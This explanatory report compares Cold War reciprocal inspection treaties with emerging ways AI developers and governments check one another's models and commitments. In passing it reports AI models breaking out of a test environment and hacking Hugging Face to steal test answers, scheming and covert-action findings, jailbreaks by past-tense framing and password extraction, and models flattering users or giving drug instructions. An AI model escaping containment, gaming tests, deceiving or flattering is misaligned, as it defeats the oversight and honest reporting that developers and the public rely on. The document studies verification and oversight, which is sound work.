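# Reciprocal inspection regimes as models for mutual verification between AI developers

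## What reciprocal inspection is and where it has been used

In a reciprocal inspection regime, each party accepts inspection by the others and has a matching right to inspect them. States have used such regimes since the Cold War to check compliance with treaties on nuclear and conventional weapons. The parties are usually rivals. A government that would otherwise refuse to admit a rival's officers to its missile bases may agree if its own officers can visit the rival's bases on the same terms. In 2026, people inside and outside the leading AI companies began asking how developers could check whether they were keeping their promises to one another, and some turned to arms control for a model.

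### Two factories

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987, illustrates the bargain. It required the United States and the Soviet Union to eliminate their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers and never to make more. The ban on future production was harder to verify. A Soviet factory in Votkinsk, a closed city about 1,000 kilometers from Moscow, had assembled the banned SS-20 missile and would continue to assemble the SS-25, a permitted missile with a similar first stage, canister and railcar. According to *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter of an official American history that the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) keeps online, the main difference was that the SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 three. Their second stages differed in length by 20 centimeters.

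The treaty therefore let the United States station up to 30 inspectors at the factory gates, around the clock, for up to 13 years. They could not go inside, but they patrolled the 4.7-kilometer perimeter, as FAS's *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk* describes, and could weigh, measure and image any railcar big enough to hold a banned missile. Eight times a year, they could also pick a missile at random and look into its opened canister. These checks were few, but a cheater could not know in advance which canister the inspectors would choose.

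In return, Soviet inspectors got the same right at Hercules Plant Number 1 in Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II missile. The arrangement was not quite symmetrical, because the plant no longer made anything the treaty banned. It had stopped making Pershing motors in June 1987, a year before the treaty took effect, according to FAS's *U.S. Preparations for INF Portal Monitoring Inspections*, and the United States had no factory making a missile that resembled a banned one. Under the treaty (Reagan Library, 1987), a party with no such factory opens an agreed former one instead. A Soviet team arrived in Utah in July 1988 and began checking vehicles as they left the plant.

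Moscow probably gained little information from this, but it gained equal standing and some leverage, because almost every right and duty applied to both sides and the treatment of inspectors at one plant affected how inspectors were treated at the other. When Soviet inspectors raised a question at Magna, American officials relied on the treaty's text and the principle that the two teams should get the same treatment. Each host therefore had a reason to behave well even without a court to enforce the rules. The most serious dispute concerned CargoScan, the American system for imaging railcars at Votkinsk. The two governments settled it with technical and operational changes that met Soviet concerns and left the system able to do its job. Apart from that dispute, FAS records, the monitoring developed much as the negotiators had envisioned. An official history may favor its own side, but the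 American mission did last its 13 years, and The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* adds that a later treaty extended it.

The gates were only one part of the system. Each government also gave the other a declaration of what it held and where, and updated it every six months. Inspectors then visited the declared bases and counted what was there. Each side could make 20 visits a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five, and ten a year for the five after that, or 185 in all. Under this system the two countries eliminated 1,846 Soviet and 846 American missiles. The treaty lapsed in August 2019 after the United States withdrew, citing Russian noncompliance (Congressional Research Service, *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, 2019).

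### Open Skies

The idea of inspection by rivals long predates the INF Treaty. In July 1955 the leaders of the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France met in Geneva. Shortly before the session on disarmament, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles cabled Washington that President Dwight Eisenhower might offer to let the Soviet Union photograph the United States from the air if the Soviet Union allowed the same in return (Office of the Historian, *Telegram From the Secretary of State to the Department of State*).

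In the *Statement on Disarmament Presented at the Geneva Conference* (1955), delivered on July 21, Eisenhower argued that disarmament agreements "without adequate reciprocal inspection" make war more likely. He admitted that nobody yet knew an inspection method that could make certain nuclear weapons had been eliminated, so he proposed starting with something easier. The United States and the Soviet Union would exchange complete blueprints of their military establishments and give each other facilities for aerial photography, and neither would have to give up any weapons first. The plan was meant to guard against surprise attack, and Eisenhower called it "but a beginning."

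The Soviet Union preferred inspection on the ground. According to a US government chronology archived by ICAAD, a human rights organization, the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, answered the same day by repeating a proposal for control posts at large ports and railway junctions. In November, according to the same chronology, the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, said Moscow would consider aerial photography at "the concluding stage" of disarmament. Washington, by contrast, had offered openness before reductions. The idea of aerial inspection was then set aside for more than thirty years.

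President George H. W. Bush revived the Open Skies proposal in 1989, when Gorbachev's government was more receptive, and widened it from two countries to the members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact. Talks opened in Ottawa in February 1990. The United States, Canada and 22 European countries, including Russia, signed the Treaty on Open Skies in Helsinki on March 24, 1992, and it took effect on January 1, 2002. The treaty allows members to fly unarmed aircraft with agreed cameras and other sensors over one another's whole territory, within yearly quotas. The United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021, but the treaty remains in force among the other members.

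These flights were meant to build confidence. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017) describes the treaty as a way to foster transparency and cooperation between militaries, on the theory that armed forces that can see one another are less likely to go to war by accident. Open Skies itself set no limits on tanks or missiles for the flights to check. START, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear arms, and its successor New START did limit those arms, and their inspections existed to check compliance. START's inspection protocol, which FAS reproduces, states this purpose in its opening lines. The distinction isn't perfectly sharp, since photographs from Open Skies flights also helped governments check compliance with other treaties.

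In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026) scored 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 on how intensive their verification was. The score combines six features, including the number of inspection mechanisms, how deep inspectors may go, and whether an inspection happens automatically or the host can delay or reject it. START scored 58.69, New START 56.84, the INF Treaty 53.74 and Open Skies 36.47. These scores are less precise than the decimals suggest, because they depend on weights the team chose, which readers can change using a tool the team built. Treaties also score higher if they follow a weapon through more phases of its life. Open Skies did not follow a weapon at all, but it still scored above the average for treaties on high-risk weapons. Wan and colleagues attribute the high scores of the American-Soviet treaties more to politics than to the danger of the weapons,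 since both governments had the same incentive to demand tough inspection and the same ability to carry it out.

### Who does the inspecting

In all of these cases the parties inspected each other, but there are other ways to check compliance. The Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden keeps a database of arms control agreements since 1817, described in its *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements*. In April 2026 about 60 people spent two days searching the database for lessons about AI. One of the results, *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, covers 99 compliance mechanisms (individual provisions for checking) in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015.

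The analysis sorts inspectors into three kinds:

- the parties themselves, as at Votkinsk and Magna;
- a new body that the treaty creates, such as the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague;
- a body that already exists, as when the Non-Proliferation Treaty relied on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which was founded in 1957.

In treaties between two states, the parties did the inspecting in 95% of mechanisms. In treaties among many states, either the treaty's own body or an outside body did so in 47.4%. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, uses the same data and gives some of the counts behind these percentages. The parties inspected in 58 of the 61 bilateral mechanisms. That leaves 38 multilateral mechanisms, and their percentages imply that the parties inspected in 20, a treaty's own body in 10 and an outside body in 8.

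Andersson Sundén and colleagues read this as strong precedent for giving a multilateral AI treaty its own inspectorate. They argue that two parties can manage mutual inspection, but that hundreds of mutual inspections are hard to coordinate, and that a rival can less easily dismiss a neutral body's findings as political. A group of *n* parties contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so the 24 original signatories of Open Skies made 276. Open Skies still functioned, and its members flew 67 observation flights in its first year. The parties themselves also ran more than half of the multilateral mechanisms in the data. Five AI companies would make only ten pairs, so on numbers alone, a small group of frontier developers (the companies that build the most capable models) is closer to the bilateral case than to a treaty with a hundred members.

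The percentages count mechanisms, so a treaty with many separate inspection provisions weighs more than a treaty with one. They don't measure whether the inspections caught any violations. The two teams also disagree on the number of agreements, which Chennery and colleagues put at 31. The sample includes only treaties whose negotiators agreed on some form of checking. Across the 128 agreements in the wider database, the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) found that 40% of regulated weapons had no oversight. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal process for inspections, and *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) reports that the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons under it until defectors exposed the program.

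Institutions ran nine of the 13 mechanisms for challenge inspections, which a party can demand when it suspects cheating. Thirteen is a small number, but the pattern suggests that governments have preferred a neutral inspector when the visit amounts to an accusation, which is relevant to rivals who distrust each other. The two teams give different advice. Chennery and colleagues would begin with governments overseeing laboratories one to one and build an international inspectorate over the longer term, while Andersson Sundén and colleagues think bilateral exchanges will not be enough.

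### What there is to inspect in an AI company

A modern AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has the file can run the model. A company produces the weights by training, which *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) divides into two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how well it does so (lower is better). Reinforcement learning then teaches it to solve problems, write code and act as an assistant. Both stages require compute, meaning the chips and the number of operations used to train or run a model. Companies can log compute in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is the work one AI chip does in an hour.

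An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. An outsider with black-box access can question the model but see only its answers. White-box access also lets them examine the model's weights and internal workings. A tester with black-box access is somewhat like the Americans at Votkinsk, who stood outside the building and measured what came out.

A rival would want to find out at least three different things, and a method that works for one may be useless for another.

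The most obvious thing to inspect is what a model can do, such as whether it can find unknown flaws in widely used software or help someone make a weapon. Evaluations test this directly, and black-box access may be enough for much of that testing. But the inspector's job is harder than it was at weapons factories. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that arms inspectors can often check whether a banned substance is present, while an AI inspector has to judge whether a capability is dangerous, and the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon.

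A rival might also want to know how carefully a company built and handled its model, including whether it tested for bad behavior during training, contained its experiments, and followed its own safety rules. Testing released products may reveal none of this. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an internal test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test they were taking. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that one of the two was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. A competitor could have tested every product on OpenAI's public list without learning that this prototype existed.

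The remaining question, whether a company is keeping a promised limit on development, is the closest match to START. Suppose a developer promises to cut the share of its compute that goes into making models more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) illustrates this with a cut from 66% to 20%. Questioning the finished model would not confirm the change. An inspector would need the company's records of what its chips were doing, and some assurance that the records cover all the chips. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) points out that a developer could get around almost any such limit by doing the forbidden work on compute that nobody is effectively monitoring.

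A company could do well on one of these counts and badly on another. For example, it might stay under a compute limit but contain its experiments carelessly, or run an excellent safety program but break a promise to slow down.

### Why the question became pressing in 2026

Until recently, AI rivals had promised each other very little, so they had little to verify. That began to change in the spring and summer of 2026. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* recounts the events. In April, Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. In June, the company called for a globally coordinated mechanism for pausing development and disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code. The Hugging Face break-in became public in July.

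A week later, on July 28, employees of the leading companies published the letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). An early count found 1,171 signatures, and by August 4 there were more than 1,300, according to *STATEMENT* (Gottheimer, 2026), a congressman's endorsement of the letter. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They warned that AI research might soon be automated, and that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems.

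Their only request was that the US government back an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI ..." They specified no limit, did not ask any company to pause, and did not mention inspection. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses "pacing the frontier" to mean moderating when AI above a given level of capability appears in a country or in the world.

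The signers said such tools are needed because each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma. Two developers might both prefer that both slow down, but each does worst if it slows while the other races ahead. An offer to slow down "if you do" is worth little when neither can see what the other is doing. Inspection shortens the time a cheater can expect to go unnoticed, and that may be enough to make a conditional promise worth giving, even though the temptation to cheat remains.

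The proposals that followed rely mostly on outsiders to do the checking. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic in September to hosting embedded evaluators, outside assessors with employee-like access. He also acknowledged that verifying compliance would be a challenge in any agreement with authoritarian governments. Under Lifland's plan, companies would report on their compute as a first step toward pacing, and third-party auditors would check the reports. This is roughly the order Eisenhower proposed, with openness before limits.

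Rival AI developers have made one small exchange directly with each other. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss over time. He proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on loss, and cross each one only after reaching a milestone in their ability to understand and monitor their models. On December 4 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing Anthropic's curve. Kaplan cautioned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. For example, it doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning stage, so a company could stay above an agreed loss and still make its models more capable. In arms control terms, the two companies have exchanged declarations, but neither has a right to check the other's.

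## How AI companies have opened their models and offices to outsiders

Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models for safety problems in the summer of 2025, more than a year before they exchanged loss curves. These tests are probably the closest that AI companies have come to reciprocal inspection. In 2026 they began promising to let auditors and nonprofits, but not each other, see how they build their models.

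### The 2025 exchange

Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own internal safety tests on models the other had already released. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, the models behind ChatGPT at the time, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. OpenAI (2025) reports that it tested the Claude models through the public API, which lets any customer's software query a model, so its access was black-box.

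The companies did grant each other one privilege by relaxing some of the safeguards outside the model, such as filters that block dangerous questions or answers. With the filters on, a tester might learn only how good the filters are. The refusals each company had trained into the model itself stayed in place, and many of the tests tried to get past them.

Some of OpenAI's tests checked whether a model prioritizes its instructions correctly. A business that builds a product on a model gives it standing instructions, called a system message, which the model should follow even if a user tries to talk it out of them. In one test, the system message contained a password and the user tried to extract it. When one prompt asked for an acrostic poem revealing the password and added that it was not "mushroom," Opus 4 wrote an acrostic about mushrooms. Both Claude models and o3 got a perfect score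 on this test. On a harder version, the Claude models matched or slightly beat OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering.

The Claude models did less well against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. OpenAI tried about 20 variations of each of 60 forbidden questions. Putting the request in the past tense worked best on the Claude models. OpenAI's o3 mostly resisted this, but o4-mini sometimes didn't. When a prompt asked how restaurant owners used to deceive health inspectors, o4-mini explained in detail, including the forged logbooks and doctored meters. It added that this is why agencies now make surprise visits and check logbooks against independent records.

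The Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of questions meant to provoke made-up answers, and were often wrong when they did answer. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined less often and made up answers more often. On tests of scheming, o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates of bad behavior.

Anthropic tested for somewhat different problems, putting OpenAI's models into simulated scenarios to see whether they would assist with misuse, flatter users, sabotage work or try to preserve themselves. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), no model appeared seriously misaligned, and o3 behaved most robustly. An unofficial summary of Anthropic's report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, adds that o3 did better than Anthropic's Opus 4 on most dimensions. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini cooperated with misuse more readily than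 the Claude models, and in some cases gave detailed instructions for making drugs. The Claude models, however, regularly flattered users.

Each company published results in which a rival's model beat one of its own. The companies released their reports simultaneously on August 27, 2025, each on its own website, and OpenAI told readers to look at both. This may have encouraged candor, since each company knew the other was about to publish too.

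### How much the scores meant

OpenAI warned that the results were not an "apples-to-apples" comparison, because each company knew its own models far better than the other's and had different access to them. Its report also gives examples of how a safety score can mislead.

In one test, users tried over several turns to talk a model out of following its system message. Human testers had found the prompts by attacking specific OpenAI models, and OpenAI then replayed them to Claude. The Claude models did very well, as OpenAI had expected, because the prompts targeted its own models' weak points. Claude may have had other weak points that the prompts did not test.

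In another case, the system message instructed the model to speak only in poems, and the user then described what sounded like a life-threatening allergic reaction. Every model gave direct medical advice instead of a poem. This counted as a failure to follow instructions under the test's scoring, but OpenAI rightly regarded it as a success.

The most instructive problem was with the jailbreak scores, for which OpenAI used an automatic grader to judge whether each answer was harmful. The Claude models scored slightly behind o3 and o4-mini, but staff read a large selection of the errors and concluded that most of the gap came from the grader. It tended to misjudge answers that redirected a request instead of flatly refusing, and it did so more often with Claude, so the inspecting company's tool was biased against the company being inspected.

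OpenAI, to its credit, found the bias and published it. But a company under inspection would not want to depend on a rival always being so scrupulous. Arms control has a partial remedy called certification, in which the parties test an instrument together before anyone uses it. OpenAI describes no such joint test in its account.

The scores are now out of date. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in early August 2025, so the results already lacked its newest model when the reports came out.

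### Was it an inspection?

The exercise fell far short of an inspection under the INF Treaty. It was voluntary, and neither company gained a right to repeat it. OpenAI's report mentions "future iterations" but does not schedule any. The tests covered only publicly available models, not internal prototypes like the one that later broke into Hugging Face.

More importantly, neither company had made a promise about development that the tests could check. The Americans at Votkinsk were looking for a banned missile, while OpenAI and Anthropic were looking for anything that seemed worrying. Such a broad search is useful for improving models, but a company can't use it to find out whether its rival is cheating.

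Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* reports that Anthropic revoked the special access shortly after the tests, in a dispute over its terms of use. The dispute wasn't about the test results, but it shows that the company being tested controlled the access. Companies have commercial reasons to be careful with such access, including the fear of distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the answers.

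A company can sometimes test a rival's models without the rival's agreement. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* describes tests it ran with Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 as well as OpenAI's own models. The tests looked for "covert actions," in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task, and found problematic behavior in models from all three companies. Such testing is somewhat like photographing a rival's bases by satellite, which arms control negotiators group with other remote intelligence as "national technical means." Neither method shows what the rival keeps inside its facilities.

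Still, the two competitors let each other choose the tests, published unflattering results, and gained information they could use. OpenAI described the tests as straightforward to run and wrote that it was critical for AI companies to "continue to hold each other accountable." The loss curves of late 2026 did not go as far, since neither company tested the other's figures.

### Embedded evaluators

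In September 2026 Amodei proposed a much deeper form of inspection, in which every frontier developer would host a team of embedded evaluators. They would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). They would check whether the company was following its safety practices and keeping its commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the training process and the finished model. Amodei called this the key step in making any promise about pacing verifiable.

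Amodei gave two reasons for urgency. The first was the worry behind *Pacing the Frontier*, that AI was starting to build its own successors. The second was the Hugging Face break-in. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

The evaluators were the first of Amodei's three steps. The second was for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, some of which would need government help because of antitrust law and other legal obstacles. The third was to seek agreement with authoritarian governments. Amodei compared the limits to Cold War treaties that capped missiles while leaving each country its deterrent. He modeled the evaluators on the supervisors whom bank regulators sometimes place among a bank's own staff.

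Bank supervision isn't reciprocal, since one bank doesn't get to send its employees into another. Anthropic likewise promised to admit evaluators whether or not anyone else did, and called on governments to require the same of its competitors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the proposal a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow suit. According to ABC News, he also said the company did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety.

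In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) offered a reason in November why a company might give outsiders access without getting anything in return. He calls it a "race to the top." When Anthropic hires someone who was attracted by one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down about it. After a few such conversations, he wrote, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sees a similar effect with customers and the press.

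This could well explain how a practice spreads, but it helps less with verification. A job candidate can tell OpenAI that Anthropic has evaluators, but not whether those evaluators are seeing everything they should, which a company needs to know if it wants to avoid slowing down alone.

Amodei seems to agree that voluntary action isn't enough. The November essay outlines possible legislation covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing more generally. He also wrote that stopping or pausing AI development altogether would be neither feasible nor desirable.

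### What the evaluators got to see

Anthropic's first announced partner was Accenture, a consulting company rather than a nonprofit. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (September 18, 2026), the two companies said that each expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would lead the work, which includes attacking models to find weaknesses and testing their safeguards. Anthropic wrote that embedded evaluators could observe models during training, follow decisions about building and releasing them, and talk to employees directly. It also acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund their work.

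On October 15 Anthropic announced a second arrangement, with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Six METR staff moved into Anthropic's offices, where they used company equipment and some internal tools. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic said it was also working with SecureBio and was in early talks with several organizations, including Hugging Face. It wanted evaluators who were expert enough to know how tests can go wrong. They also had to be independent, meaning they should own no shares in Anthropic and not depend on it financially or operationally.

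Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reported that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. But Anthropic can require METR to remove some sensitive information from what it publishes, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A report from METR three weeks later showed how both statements are true.

METR examined how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. This is close to the question that worried the signers of *Pacing the Frontier*, and a rival would want to know the answer. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any information that was not already public. In exchange, METR could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR could also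 state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for reaching them.

METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information. METR also noted that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. This makes its absence a more serious problem, because an outside reader can't check whether METR chose the right interpretation.

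Anthropic had tried a milder version of this in 2025, when it let METR read the passages it had cut from the public version of a pilot risk report and asked METR to comment on whether the cuts were appropriate. In both cases, METR could warn readers about what they were missing.

Anthropic said the 2026 redactions removed information that "could accelerate other AI developers." That is a reasonable concern, and it also explains why the companies turned to third parties. If OpenAI's staff had been the ones in the building, redaction would have been pointless, because they would already have seen what Anthropic wanted to keep from them. In its October update, Anthropic gave information about compute and training as an example of what is too commercially sensitive to publish, but a rival would need that information to check a promise to slow down.

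An embedded evaluator can therefore see what a rival can't, but the rival has to trust the evaluator's account. The Soviet Union had its own inspectors in Utah, so it did not have to rely on a summary from an American nonprofit.

### The White House Accord

While Anthropic was making these arrangements, the US government obtained a broader but looser promise. On September 29, 2026, the White House unveiled its Accord on Super Intelligence, which SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed. At the event, the vice president stressed that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The signers made voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Open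 Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding.

The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies met with the administration's AI task force and agreed to several. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place. The companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance, according to the White House text reproduced in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. One purpose of the controls is to "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways," as happened at Hugging Face.

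These deadlines are for setting up a system and don't specify how well it must work. Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could hire an auditor on December 31, give it narrow access, and still meet the deadline. The deadlines also don't give Google any right to see what Meta's auditor finds.

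They still create a small amount of reciprocity. Six competitors have accepted the same duties on the same dates, so if one has no auditor in January, the other five will probably find out. That may put some pressure on that company, and it gives all six a little more reason to believe they are not acting alone. But they learn only that an inspection is taking place, not its result.

### Who controls the inspectors

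SE Gyges, who writes the newsletter *Very Sane AI*, made the harshest case against Anthropic's plan. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, published in mid-September, before METR's team moved in, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because Anthropic can take back any authority METR has, METR isn't really independent, and it has too few people.

The most serious complaint is about authority. Amodei's comparison with banking doesn't hold here, because a bank can't send its government supervisors home when it dislikes their findings, and METR lacks that protection. Anthropic chose its evaluators and invited them in. METR can publish its conclusions without Anthropic's approval, and throwing it out after so public a welcome would be embarrassing. Embarrassment is a real deterrent, but it tends to be weakest when the stakes are highest, such as when a company is about to lose its lead.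 Amodei's proposed legislation would be a better answer, because a legal requirement for embedded evaluators would stop a company from ending the arrangement.

Gyges questioned METR's independence, quoting its disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argued that METR would probably have to recuse itself under the rules for accountants, who generally can't audit people they have lived with or dated. Anthropic's ban on evaluators owning shares addresses financial ties but not social ones.

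Few people know how to evaluate a frontier model, and many of them know each other, which could make them less impartial. Accenture is further removed from this group, but it has a commercial interest in AI because it helps businesses and governments deploy it. Anthropic presents this experience as an advantage, but it could also make an evaluator reluctant to give bad news about a technology that its clients are buying. A rival's inspectors, like the Americans at Votkinsk, wouldn't have either problem. However, a rival has the opposite bias and may exaggerate what it finds.

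METR's team of six is small, and it is supposed to understand how a whole company trains its models. The INF Treaty allowed up to 30 inspectors at a single factory gate, mostly to check whether one kind of missile came out. Team size isn't the only factor, though. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators' expertise and the use of repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reported.

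These arrangements could also concentrate power in the companies that already lead. Amodei acknowledged in September that Anthropic's support for regulation gets it accused of regulatory capture, or shaping the rules to suit itself. Anthropic and Accenture alone plan to spend $2 billion, and a small competitor could not pay that if it became the normal price of being a trusted developer. An agreement among leading companies to limit the pace of progress might protect their lead too. A single evaluator embedded in several companies would also hold secrets from all of them.

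Amodei replies that the public must have a say in how AI is used, and that slowing down gives it time to deliberate. He also wants governments to set the requirements. This answers part of the objection, because a legislature can exempt small developers or pay for the inspectors. It doesn't remove the tension Amodei described in November, which is that Anthropic can do more to move others toward better practices if it is the leading company, but being ahead also speeds up the field.

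### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator working inside an AI company needs the company's employees to be willing to talk. In October 2026, less than a month after Altman promised to follow Anthropic's example, a dispute at OpenAI raised the question of what employees are allowed to say.

On October 9 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust." The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated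 with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three also said they feared that the company's messages about the firings had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public record doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI may have had good grounds, since a company can welcome an evaluator and still legitimately restrict how its employees share secrets. But either way, the case is a problem for embedded evaluation. If Korbak is right, a company punished someone for helping an inspector. Even if OpenAI is right, researchers who dealt with an evaluator broke company rules, and their colleagues may now decide it is safer to say little. In both cases, it would help to have written rules, agreed with the evaluator in advance, on what staff may tell the evaluator. The treaty provided written rules at Magna, where American officials could look up the answer when Soviet inspectors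 raised a question.

### Who inspects whom

The table compares the arrangements so far. Only the 2025 exercise let two developers inspect each other, and it gave neither a lasting right to do so.

| Arrangement | Who inspects whom | What they see | Who learns the result | Does the right run both ways? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint exercise, 2025 | Anthropic and OpenAI test each other | Answers from released models, with some outside safeguards relaxed | The public, through two reports | Yes, but for one round only |
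| Tests of rivals' public models | OpenAI and Apollo Research test models from Google and Anthropic, as well as OpenAI's own | The behavior of released models | The public | No formal right exists |
| METR at Anthropic, 2026 | A nonprofit inspects a company | Internal tools and information, with access like an employee's | METR sees the evidence; the public gets conclusions and a redacted report | No |
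| Accenture at Anthropic, 2026 | A consulting company inspects a company | Models in training, company decisions and staff, under the plan | No reporting standard yet | No |
| White House Accord, from December 2026 | An auditor inspects the company that hires it | The deadlines do not specify | A committee of the company's own board reviews compliance; no deadline for publishing audits | No, although all six signers accept the same duty |
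| Loss curves, late 2026 | Nobody; OpenAI and Anthropic each publish their own | Each company's record of pretraining loss | The public | Both disclosed, but neither may check the other |

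## How governments test AI models, separately and together

A government can often see more of a company's unreleased models than the company's competitors can. The United States tests models from most of its leading developers, and Britain tests some of the same ones. The two countries have also tested models together, but they are allies. The United States and China have agreed only to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents.

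### American testing

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models for the US government. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. It reached agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, and announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026.

The agreements let CAISI evaluate models before and after public release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards, much as Anthropic and OpenAI relaxed some of theirs for each other in 2025. Staff from other agencies can take part, and some testing can happen in classified settings. Classified testing gives CAISI an advantage over any private evaluator, because much of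 what a government knows about weapons is secret and a company could not write tests based on it.

By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. NIST's announcement does not name the models or give any results. One purpose it lists for the agreements is to give the government a clear understanding of "the state of international AI competition." CAISI's testing therefore serves national advantage as well as safety, and Chinese officials would surely count that against it if the United States proposed CAISI as a neutral inspector.

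In June, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave the government a second way to get access to companies' models. Under its voluntary framework, developers give the government up to 30 days of access before a release. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, note that the order never directly mentions testing. The order gives the lead to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency, and leaves NIST with a consultative role. It was unclear whether the framework would connect to CAISI's evaluations or run separately from them.

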